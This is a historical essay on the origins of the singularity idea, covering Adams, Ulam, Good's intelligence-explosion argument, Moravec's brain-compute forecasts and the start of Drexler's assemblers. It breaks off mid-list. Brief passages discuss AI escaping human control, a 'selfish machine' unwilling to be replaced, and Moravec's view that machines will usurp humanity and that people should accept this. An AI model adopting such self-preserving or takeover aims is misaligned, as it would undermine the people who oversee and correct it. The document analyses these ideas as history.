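# Where the idea of the technological singularity came from: Moravec, Drexler, Vinge and Kurzweil, 1976 to 2005

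## Ideas of accelerating progress and intelligent machines before 1983

The technological singularity is a predicted transition beyond which existing ways of forecasting fail. Most writers on the subject expect greater-than-human intelligence to cause it. They argue that technical progress has been speeding up for a long time, that it will soon produce machines more intelligent than people, and that these machines will then take over the work of advancing technology.

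Four writers did most to give the idea its modern form. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast robots with human abilities in papers from 1976 and in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that would build objects under programmed control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in this sense in a 1983 magazine article and expanded on it in a 1993 essay. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990 and reached a much larger readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

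Two ideas were in print before Moravec, Drexler, Vinge or Kurzweil wrote on the subject. One is accelerating change, the claim that technical progress speeds up over time. The other is the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. The two ideas have separate origins, and neither implies the other.

### Accelerating change

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) tried to measure the rate of progress using coal. Measured as usable power, the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same rate to ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a ship with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835. Adams accepted this result as accurate enough without comparing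 it with a real ship from 1835. Doubling every ten years multiplies a quantity by 1,024 in a century, which agrees with his remark that the forces at work had grown a thousandfold or more since 1800.

Adams based his law on about sixty years of coal figures and a good deal of guesswork, which he acknowledged. He admitted that he had no figures from before 1800. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling period of 25 or 50 years, and added that the period matters little once the reader accepts the acceleration. He then proposed a stronger rule, the "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. A quantity that starts at 2 would grow to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in successive centuries. Adams chose this formula because it was simple and said that any other would do as well.

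Adams's conclusions nonetheless come close to those of the 1980s. He wrote that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. One more generation of acceleration would require "a new social mind", and thought would have to enter a new phase with its own laws. Adams also saw the standard objection that if the mind grew like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth, and he allowed that its expansion might already be nearly over. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he went further five years later, in 1909, when he extrapolated progress to "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They count him among the forerunners whom most accounts of the singularity movement overlook, so he is better evidence that the idea was available early than that anyone in the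 1980s took it from him. The new mind he described was also human, and the chapter does not discuss thinking machines.

The word "singularity" came from mathematicians. After John von Neumann, whose work ranged from quantum theory to the first electronic computers, died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

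Ulam recorded the conversation in that one sentence and gave no date for it. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence but not in this one, so a reader cannot tell which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In a letter about the first draft, Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. He expected to have time for changes, so the haste is no reason to doubt that the conversation took place, but it is some reason not to rely on the exact phrasing.

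The phrase may be partly technical. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam compared von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. A function cannot be extended this way to an essential singularity. On this reading, the two men were talking about a point where extrapolation from the past breaks down.

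Nothing in the sentence concerns intelligent machines. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but a paraphrase cannot establish his exact words. Vinge thought, however, that von Neumann had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

### The intelligence explosion

The expectation that machines would overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described how this could happen. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote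 that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route in more detail. He wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The result would be an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

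The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
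4. An "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps show only that the machine designs better than people do, but Good needed it to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing step in *The Singularity*. He assumed that people design the first such machine. Because it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

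Even with this repair, the argument does not establish how large each improvement will be. If each generation adds half as much intelligence as the one before, intelligence could rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on forever without passing 2. An explosion requires improvements that do not shrink too fast, so Good's premises do not justify his word "unquestionably". Chalmers treats large gains as a separate premise, and he notes that the whole argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

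Even if a machine could build a better one, it might not do so. Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers allows for the problem by saying that his conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, deliberate prevention and disinclination.

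Good's last step depends on the machine being docile, and his view of how to secure this changed. In 1959 he wrote that the machines might bring about a Utopia or exterminate the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. His 1965 condition is odder, because it relies on the machine itself to explain how people can control it. If the machine is not docile, steps one to four still hold and only the comforting conclusion fails. Readers can easily miss this because quotations often omit the condition, as Chalmers does by ending the passage just before it. Vinge kept the condition but rejected the hope behind it, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

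The five steps do not show whether anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought someone probably would within the twentieth century, and he expected the machine to transform society in "an unimaginable way". He also believed that human survival depended on building it early. Both his twentieth-century date and his earlier guess of 1978 were wrong, but these errors do not count against the reasoning about what such a machine would do.

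### Moore's law around 1980

Good did not derive his dates from any measured trend in computing. He finished the first draft of his paper in April 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The trend that the writers of the 1980s relied on first appeared in print two years later.

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out in the magazine *Electronics* that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about once a year. He projected about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, lowered the expected rate to a doubling about every two years, and this version was current around 1980. Intel's own products fitted it well. Its first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and the 8086 of 1978 had about 29,000, a doubling about every 1.9 years.

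Moore's law in this form is an observation about how many components chip makers had been able to put on a chip and how many they expected to fit in future. Speed and cost improved along with the number, because smaller transistors switch faster and each one costs less, so it was natural to read the law as a forecast of computing power in general. The law does not cover software. Chalmers regards software as the biggest bottleneck to artificial intelligence, and he does not think that extrapolating hardware trends is a good guide to when it will arrive.

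### Exponential growth and growth to infinity

A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially, and exponential growth has no singularity in it. Let x stand for the level of technology, with x = 1 at the start, and suppose that x grows at a constant 10 per cent of its current value each year:

dx/dt = 0.1x

The solution is x = e^(0.1t), where t is the number of years. After ten years x is about 2.7, and after a hundred it is about 22,000. It keeps doubling every 6.9 years but is finite at every date. From any point on the curve, past growth looks slow and future growth looks steep, so no year is special.

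Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises with the level of technology, because better technology makes people or machines better at improving it:

dx/dt = 0.1x²

The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), and at year ten the denominator is zero. This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. The two equations begin with the same rate of growth and then part company:

| Year | x if dx/dt = 0.1x | x if dx/dt = 0.1x² |
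|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | no meaningful value |

In the second case, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Adams's formula of squares also grows quickly, but each squaring takes a full century, so it never reaches infinity in a finite time.

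The outcome is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback. If the exponent is 1.1 instead of 2, x still becomes infinite, but not until year 100. After ten years, that curve is at 2.87 and the plain exponential is at 2.72, a difference too small to detect in figures as rough as Adams's. Even a fairly long historical record of acceleration may therefore fit both a curve that reaches infinity and one that never does.

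Intelligent machines offered a reason to expect the stronger feedback. Chalmers traces this idea, the "speed explosion", to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an artificial intelligence researcher. Suppose that designers need two years of working time to double processor speed, and that machines of human ability, running on those processors, become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. The calculation holds only if design time is the only delay. If factories need six months to make each new generation, however fast the designers think, doublings can never come less than six months apart, and growth is exponential again. Chalmers adds that physical law rules out infinite speed, though he thinks speed and intelligence might go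 far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits.

### Three meanings of the word

The singularity writers used the mathematical term loosely. Vinge, a mathematician, called the change he expected "an exponential runaway", although exponential growth never becomes singular. Fisher and Severini cite a survey that found nine overlapping theories of what the singularity is. The three most important meanings match a 2007 classification that Chalmers credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence.

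In the first meaning, the singularity results from steady acceleration along a known curve, as in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Adams's ideas also fit this meaning. The second meaning is a limit to prediction, which Vinge argued superhuman intelligence would bring about. Ulam's sentence combines the first two meanings. The third is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers considers the core sense of the term.

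Different evidence is relevant to each meaning. Figures for coal or transistors can support steady acceleration even if nobody ever builds an intelligent machine. An intelligence explosion could follow a century of stagnation if someone eventually built a machine good enough to start it. The first two meanings are also in tension, because a writer who predicts the date of the singularity from a curve relies on the kind of extrapolation that, on the second meaning, is about to fail.

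## Moravec's forecast of human-level robots from computing power

Hans Moravec based his dates for intelligent machines on the falling price of computing. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, plotted how much computing a dollar had bought in past years, and extended the line to the year when an affordable machine would match the brain. He called that match human equivalence. He repeated the exercise with new figures for more than twenty years, so readers can check his forecasts against one another and against the computers built since.

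### Why Moravec measured computing power

In the 1970s Moravec was working at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a vehicle that would use a television camera to find its way around obstacles. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that his program needed several minutes to process each picture, and that he often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change had helped. He had to leave many promising ideas untried because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that the computers used in artificial intelligence (AI) research were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing, for which the human nervous system has special wiring.

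John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, thought the computers were fast enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's view that the field instead needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy humorously put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. The date of human-level robots could be forecast only if Moravec was right, because he could plot the price of transistors but nobody could predict when theoretical breakthroughs would come.

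Moravec also drew on zoology to argue that engineers could build intelligence. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and imaging eyes separately from vertebrates, he noted, and birds learn with parts of the brain that mammals lack. He described a film in which an octopus, after repeated failures, pulls the cork from a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. If blind evolution had produced intelligence more than once, he reasoned, the design problem could not be impossibly hard. He compared AI with early aviation. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but steam-powered aircraft had too little power for their weight, and designers refined their wings only after they had engines strong enough to lift a poor design. The animal evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew, because these animals solve puzzles and respond well to training but, as he acknowledged, no other species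 has developed a technological culture.

### The calculation of 1976 to 1978

Moravec wrote the first version of the essay in July 1976 and sold a version to the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. He used two methods to measure the gap between the brain and the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories.

Moravec based his first estimate on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. He assumed that the visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as sharpening an edge, and that the eye handles ten images a second. The visual system would then perform 10,000 such operations on whole images every second. A PDP-10 computer needed at least 160 seconds for one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided this figure by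 about ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

The second estimate covers the whole brain and uses information theory. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, Moravec defined its computing power as

CP = log₂ N / t

in bits per second. On this measure a rock does no computing, because anyone can predict its next state. In one microsecond the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That gives 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 × 10⁶ bits a second. Moravec lowered the figure to about 8.5 × 10⁶, mainly because different sequences of instructions can lead to the same result.

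For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond:

CP = (40 × 10⁹ bits) / (10⁻³ seconds) = 40 × 10¹² bits per second

Dividing one figure by the other gives 4.7 million, which Moravec rounded down to "about a million". His counting method affected the result more than the rounding did. He credited the brain with every combination of firings that independent neurons could produce, but the computer only with the distinct results of its instructions. Moravec recognized this himself. A processor with 100,000 switching devices, each able to change in 100 nanoseconds, would score 10¹² bits a second if engineers could rewire it freely for each task. That would reduce the ratio from millions to 40. He kept the larger figure because rewiring a machine for every task would take far too long.

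Moravec next projected how far the price of computing would fall. A transistor cost about $100 in 1951 and a twentieth of a cent in 1976, so the price fell tenfold roughly every five years. In 1978, about $1,000 would buy a small machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. Moravec expected the same money to buy the equivalent of a million such machines in ten years. At the steady rate, that would have taken fifteen years. He reached ten by assuming that mass demand for microprocessors would cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years, as had happened with transistor radios and pocket calculators.

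If software kept pace, machines able to think as well as people would therefore begin to appear around 1988. Fifteen years later, such a machine would cost as little as a pocket calculator.

Moravec later remembered the cost in this forecast as higher than it was. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, an advance text from his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec (1998) wrote that the *Analog* article had implausibly asked someone to invest billions of dollars. A million of the $1,000 machines would have cost a billion dollars in 1978, but the article forecast that a buyer who waited ten years would need only a million dollars.

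### The retina and *Mind Children*

By the mid-1980s no such machine was close to being built, and Moravec redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988). He dropped the count of neuron firings and started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood its function and programmers had written software that did roughly the same job.

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, set out the steps:

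1. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, for instance whether it contains an edge or a movement, about ten times a second.
2. A computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result.
3. The retina therefore does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.
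4. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise.
5. Matching the whole brain therefore takes about 10 trillion instructions a second.

This method improved on the one from 1978. The earlier calculation measured how many states the neurons could enter, whereas the retina comparison measures useful work and uses computer programs that already existed. The weak step is the fourth, where the choice of multiplier can change the answer by a factor of 100. Scaling by neurons alone would have given 1 trillion, and scaling by volume alone would have given 100 trillion.

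Moravec's new price curve ran from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to the computers of the 1980s. The cost of a given amount of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, or by half about every two years. A typical desk computer needed a millionfold improvement, which would take forty years, until 2028. A Cray 2 needed to become 10,000 times faster at the same price, which would take nearly 27 years at that rate, somewhat longer than Moravec's "a little over twenty years".

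In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. A Street Tech review of the book also gives $1,000 for the personal computer. Moravec later recalled this price as $10,000, in both the 1998 preface and the 2004 retrospective. On the book's curve, a tenfold difference in price corresponds to almost seven years, so the error makes the original forecast look more cautious than it was. The preface also contrasts the $10,000 machine with the $1,000 machine of the new book, which suggests that his forecast had grown bolder, but the price was $1,000 in both books.

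### The revision of 1998

Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) kept his estimate of 1 billion instructions a second for the retina but scaled it to the whole brain by volume alone. He multiplied by 100,000 to get 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In 2004 he described the change as a move from counting neurons to measuring volume, but his 1989 article shows that the earlier multiplier was already halfway between the neuron and volume ratios.

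He offered two checks on the new figure. The first compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, the ratio that computer buyers had settled on by experience. But they chose it for convenience, so the agreement is weak evidence about brains. The second check used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec rated its special chips at 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is also weak, because he had no independent measurement of that fraction.

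In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange published by the journal that opens with Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to using the retina at all. He argued that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. From the signals passing between groups of cortical neurons, he made a rough estimate of 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the retina could mislead in either direction. Because it must be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed it unusually tightly, or may have been kept from giving it a better design.

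An error of this size has a modest effect on the date. On the 1988 curve, multiplying the brain's requirement by 100 adds about thirteen years. The growth rate matters more. In 1997 a personal computer managed a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the power required, so it was twenty doublings short. If capacity doubles every year, as Moravec believed it was then doing, personal computers reach the required power in 2017. Doubling every eighteen months gives 2027, and doubling every two years gives 2037. Moravec forecast that the required power would arrive in the 2020s, and in home computers before 2030, so he allowed for some slowing.

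The table puts the forecasts side by side, with the 1978 figure converted at roughly one million instructions a second for each PDP-10.

| Forecast made in | Instructions per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 essay | about 1 trillion | $1 million system | about 1988 |
| 1978 essay | about 1 trillion | pocket-calculator price | about 2003 |
| About 1980, as he later recalled | about 1 trillion | supercomputer costing millions | about 2000 |
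| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 100 trillion | home computer, about $1,000 | 2020s |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold in each decade. His forecast date for a cheap machine with that power slipped by more than 25 years between 1978 and 1988, mostly because the 1978 essay assumed that the price of computing would fall a thousandfold in ten years, while *Mind Children* assumed the same fall would take twenty. The date stayed the same after 1988 because faster progress in computing offset the higher estimate.

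### The forecast against the prices of 2025 and 2026

The supercomputer arrived earlier than Moravec had forecast. He noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second.

Whether a personal computer has met Moravec's targets depends on which chip one counts. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5060, a graphics card launched in 2025 at $299, can perform about 19 trillion arithmetic operations a second. A complete computer costing roughly $1,000 could therefore pass the 1988 target about five years early. The 1998 target of 100 trillion is harder to meet. The $999 RTX 5080 of the same year reaches about 56 trillion, and the $1,999 RTX 5090 about 105 trillion. Shop prices in 2025 and 2026 were often higher than these launch prices, but on the curve in *Mind Children* even doubling the price would delay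 the date by only two years.

A graphics card gets its speed by applying the same operation to many numbers at once. This works well for detecting edges in an image, the task on which Moravec based his figure, but not for every program. An ordinary processor with eight cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, executes 160 billion instructions a second. That is about a sixtieth of the 1988 target and a six-hundredth of the 1998 one. Moravec's forecast of the price of computing four decades ahead was therefore very accurate if graphics cards count, but too optimistic by a decade or so if only ordinary processors do.

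### Whether hardware brings software with it

McCarthy had disputed at Stanford whether fast computers would lead to intelligent ones, but he accepted Moravec's projections of computer power. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a reader's report for Harvard University Press, McCarthy (1986) recommended publication and called these extrapolations "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He also asked for more frankness about wishful thinking, but in his letter he applied this to the ideas for building extremely small computers.

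The Virginia Tech machine supports the objection. By Moravec's 1988 figure it matched a human brain in computing power, but nobody had a program that would have made it think like one. Moravec claimed that progress in AI follows the computing power researchers can afford, because they find good programs by trial and error and slow machines allow few trials. He did not claim that speed alone would make a machine think like a human.

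Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI made disappointing progress, which seemed to refute Moravec. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) answered that AI researchers had not benefited from the gain. In the mid-1960s they had used machines costing $10 million. As funds shrank and laboratories multiplied, they moved to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Each step down in price cancelled the improvement in computing, so a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, equivalent on his scale to the brainpower of an insect.

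After 1990 the machines could get no cheaper, and the power available to each program began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec listed the advances that followed, in which computers read print and handwriting, transcribed continuous speech and steered vehicles along roads. He used chess as a comparison because computer companies had lent chess programmers their largest machines all along, and chess programs had improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stood still.

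The economist Robin Hanson thought Moravec had chosen convenient examples. He said many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they believed that processing speed limited progress in those fields. These researchers had turned instead to problems where they thought the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, which a faster computer would not fix. Moravec answered that they had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as a vast store of knowledge. This concedes part of Hanson's point, since faster computers alone would not supply the knowledge.

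Hanson also asked whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, then a sponsor could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out the consequences in a small model. A researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves annually. With 1,000 researchers, the workstations reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the sponsor keeps only 125 researchers and spends the savings on hardware, they reach that speed in year 17, and with ten researchers they reach it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries in that time, because discovery depends partly on luck, which depends on the number of attempts.

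Hanson replied that the model left out the important factors, which were how many trials were needed and how that number depended on people and machines. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec had no estimate of the number of trials needed. His reason to expect success eventually was that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ trials, each the life of one animal. That limit is far too large to predict a date.

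AI's progress since about 2012 fits Moravec's view better than McCarthy's, because much of it has come from training learning programs with far more computing power and data. It also shows that Moravec's forecast left out the computing power needed to produce a mind, which is greater than the 100 trillion instructions a second he gave for running one. In 1998 he suggested that factories would train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those the robots carried, but he did not include these computers when he calculated the date.

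### Whether Moravec forecast computers or minds

Readers of *Mind Children* still disagree about what Moravec predicted would happen by 2030. Some think the forecast covers only hardware. The sentence about the $1,000 computer concerns operations per second, and Moravec raised the question of software separately in 1989. The title of the 1998 paper also mentions only hardware. Others think he promised machines that think. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing the book in *The New York Review of Books* in February 1990, described the forecast as practical robots achieving human equivalence in "a mere forty years".

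Moravec forecast both computing speed and humanlike performance, and he often treated the first forecast as if it were the second. In *Mind Children* he described a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, reasoning far better than they do and roughly matching them in perception and movement. In 1989 he expected general-purpose robots for factories and some homes by about 2000, robots that could imagine the results of their actions by 2020, and reasoning programs that robot makers could buy ready-made by 2030. He added that combining these programs with the robots might take many more years. In the 1998 preface he summed up his 1988 forecast as one of "humanlike performance", so he remembered it as more than a forecast of speed.

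Moravec estimated when robots would reach each level of ability by comparing animal brains with the projected growth in computing power. The preface outlines four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. Human ancestors took about 300 million years to get from an insect's level of complexity to a lizard's, and about 50 million to get from a monkey's to a human's. Moravec admitted that a decade was probably too short for the early generations and too long for the later ones.

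This second forecast did worse than the first. The household robot due by 2000 did not appear, and Moravec called it the one big exception among the near-term predictions in *Mind Children*. Several small companies had sold robots that followed walls and markers, but too few customers wanted them. He then predicted small home vacuum robots by 2005 and universal robots by 2010. The vacuum robots went on sale in time, but the universal robots did not. In his 1998 paper, he gave a reason to expect robots to be late. He compared computing to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally the peaks of movement, hand-eye coordination and social life. He thought the water would reach those peaks within half a century, by about 2048.

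### Machines as descendants

Moravec thought development would continue after machines reached human equivalence. In the 1978 essay he called intelligent machines the final step in a revolution in the nature of life. Genetic evolution stores information in DNA and can test a change only by producing a new body. Animals that learn can try something new without waiting for a new generation, and animals that teach one another can pass on the result. People added foresight, language and printing, and culture now changes far faster than genes do. On this account, human bodies are the last slow part of the system, and culture can continue without DNA once machines can do everything people do.

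Moravec gave an economic argument for expecting this. He wrote that machines only as clever as people would still have large advantages over humans. They would cost less to produce and maintain, and engineers could build them to work on the ocean floor or in space, where keeping a person alive is very expensive. They could also work as engineers and programmers on their own design, making each generation smarter than the last. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but in Moravec's account it comes from competition and falling costs rather than a single decisive invention.

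He then applied the argument to whole societies. In space, he argued, communities with more machines and fewer people would expand faster and eventually account for most of the intelligent activity in the solar system. People would become a "parasitic drag", and the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. A descendant of human culture, but not of human genes, would inherit the universe. In a passage of *Mind Children* reproduced on organism.earth, he described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

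The premise that fast-growing communities come to outnumber slow ones is nearly arithmetic. The rest of the argument depends on whether any community would choose to replace its members and whether the others would let it. Moravec treated that choice as settled by competition. He also thought people should welcome the outcome, which needs a separate argument because winning a competition doesn't make an outcome good. He argued that everyone dies anyway, that people already place their hopes in their children and their culture, and that a more capable culture could survive an asteroid or a new virus. He added that the machines could preserve the information in human minds and genes and recreate people if needed. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said he saw no alternative to retirement and that the trick was to handle it gracefully.

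### Mind uploading

Moravec proposed that people unwilling to retire become machines themselves by transferring their minds out of their brains, a process now known as mind uploading. He rejected two easier routes, genetic engineering and brain transplants. Genetic engineers could improve the human body, but it would still consist of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and of neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. In *After Life* he called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons could transplant a brain into a robot body, but the patient would keep the brain's fixed intelligence.

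Moravec presented it as an imagined operation. The patient lies awake with an open skull while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the top layer of tissue and record its signals, and the surgeon writes a program that reproduces them. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the real tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and moves on to the next. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one. In the 1978 version, the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons and uses fine wires and relays instead of electrodes, but the reasoning is the same.

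Moravec's argument depends on the procedure being gradual, because a sudden copy of a brain looks like a second person. In the gradual procedure, the patient never loses consciousness, each replacement is small, and no single one seems to end the patient's life. Moravec concluded that the mind must have moved.

Penrose thought the button proved nothing. He wrote in his review that parts of the brain work so subtly that a patient might well not notice losing a small piece. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice anything, and awareness could fade without the patient complaining. The program would still report that all was well, because its makers had designed it to send the same signals as the tissue. The test can show that behaviour stays the same, but it can show that experience does too only if the right signals are enough for experience, which is the point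 in dispute.

Penrose set out three positions on that point. If thought is simply computation, both Moravec's forecast and the operation can succeed. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious. In that case, the forecast of capable robots could still come true, but the patient would not survive the operation. Penrose himself believed that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can imitate, in which case both fail. He complained that Moravec assumed the first position without telling his readers that it was controversial.

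The operation also needs more computing power than Moravec's forecast provides for. In his 1998 paper he calculated that 100 million MIPS allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and would be enough only for efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. A surgeon who copied the brain in finer detail would therefore need a more powerful computer than one that only matches human performance.

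In Moravec's account, a person uploaded by the operation could think a thousand times faster, keep a spare copy in case of accidents and travel between planets as a signal. If the original stayed active during such a trip, two people would have equal claims to be the patient, and so would a thousand copies. Copying therefore raises a further difficulty for the idea that a mind simply moves from one place to another. Moravec accepted that several copies could have equal claims. He expected them to merge their memories afterwards, and strangers to trade theirs, until most of what anyone remembered had happened to somebody else and ideas such as death and identity lost their present meaning.

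## Drexler's argument that molecular machines and automated design would speed each other up

While Moravec extrapolated the future of computing from past prices, K. Eric Drexler started from physics and chemistry, asking which machines the laws of nature allow and how engineers might reach them from the tools of the 1980s. He expected two technologies to matter most. Assemblers would be molecular machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control, and automated engineering would be software that generates and tests designs with little or no human help. Drexler argued that each would speed up the other, and that together they would bring much of technology to its physical limits in a short time.

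### From protein design to assemblers

Drexler (1981) first published the idea in *Molecular engineering*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argued that chemists who could design protein molecules could go on to build molecular machinery that would position reactive groups, the parts of molecules that form new bonds, with atomic precision. Engineers could then make devices to complex atomic specifications and avoid the obstacles facing ordinary microtechnology. He also discussed uses in computing and biology. By 1985 he was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers", according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, and in 1986 he set out the whole argument in a book for general readers.

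The route that Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), proposed starts from the living cell and has five steps:

1. Cells already contain programmable molecular machines. A ribosome joins amino acids into a protein in the order that a strand of RNA specifies.
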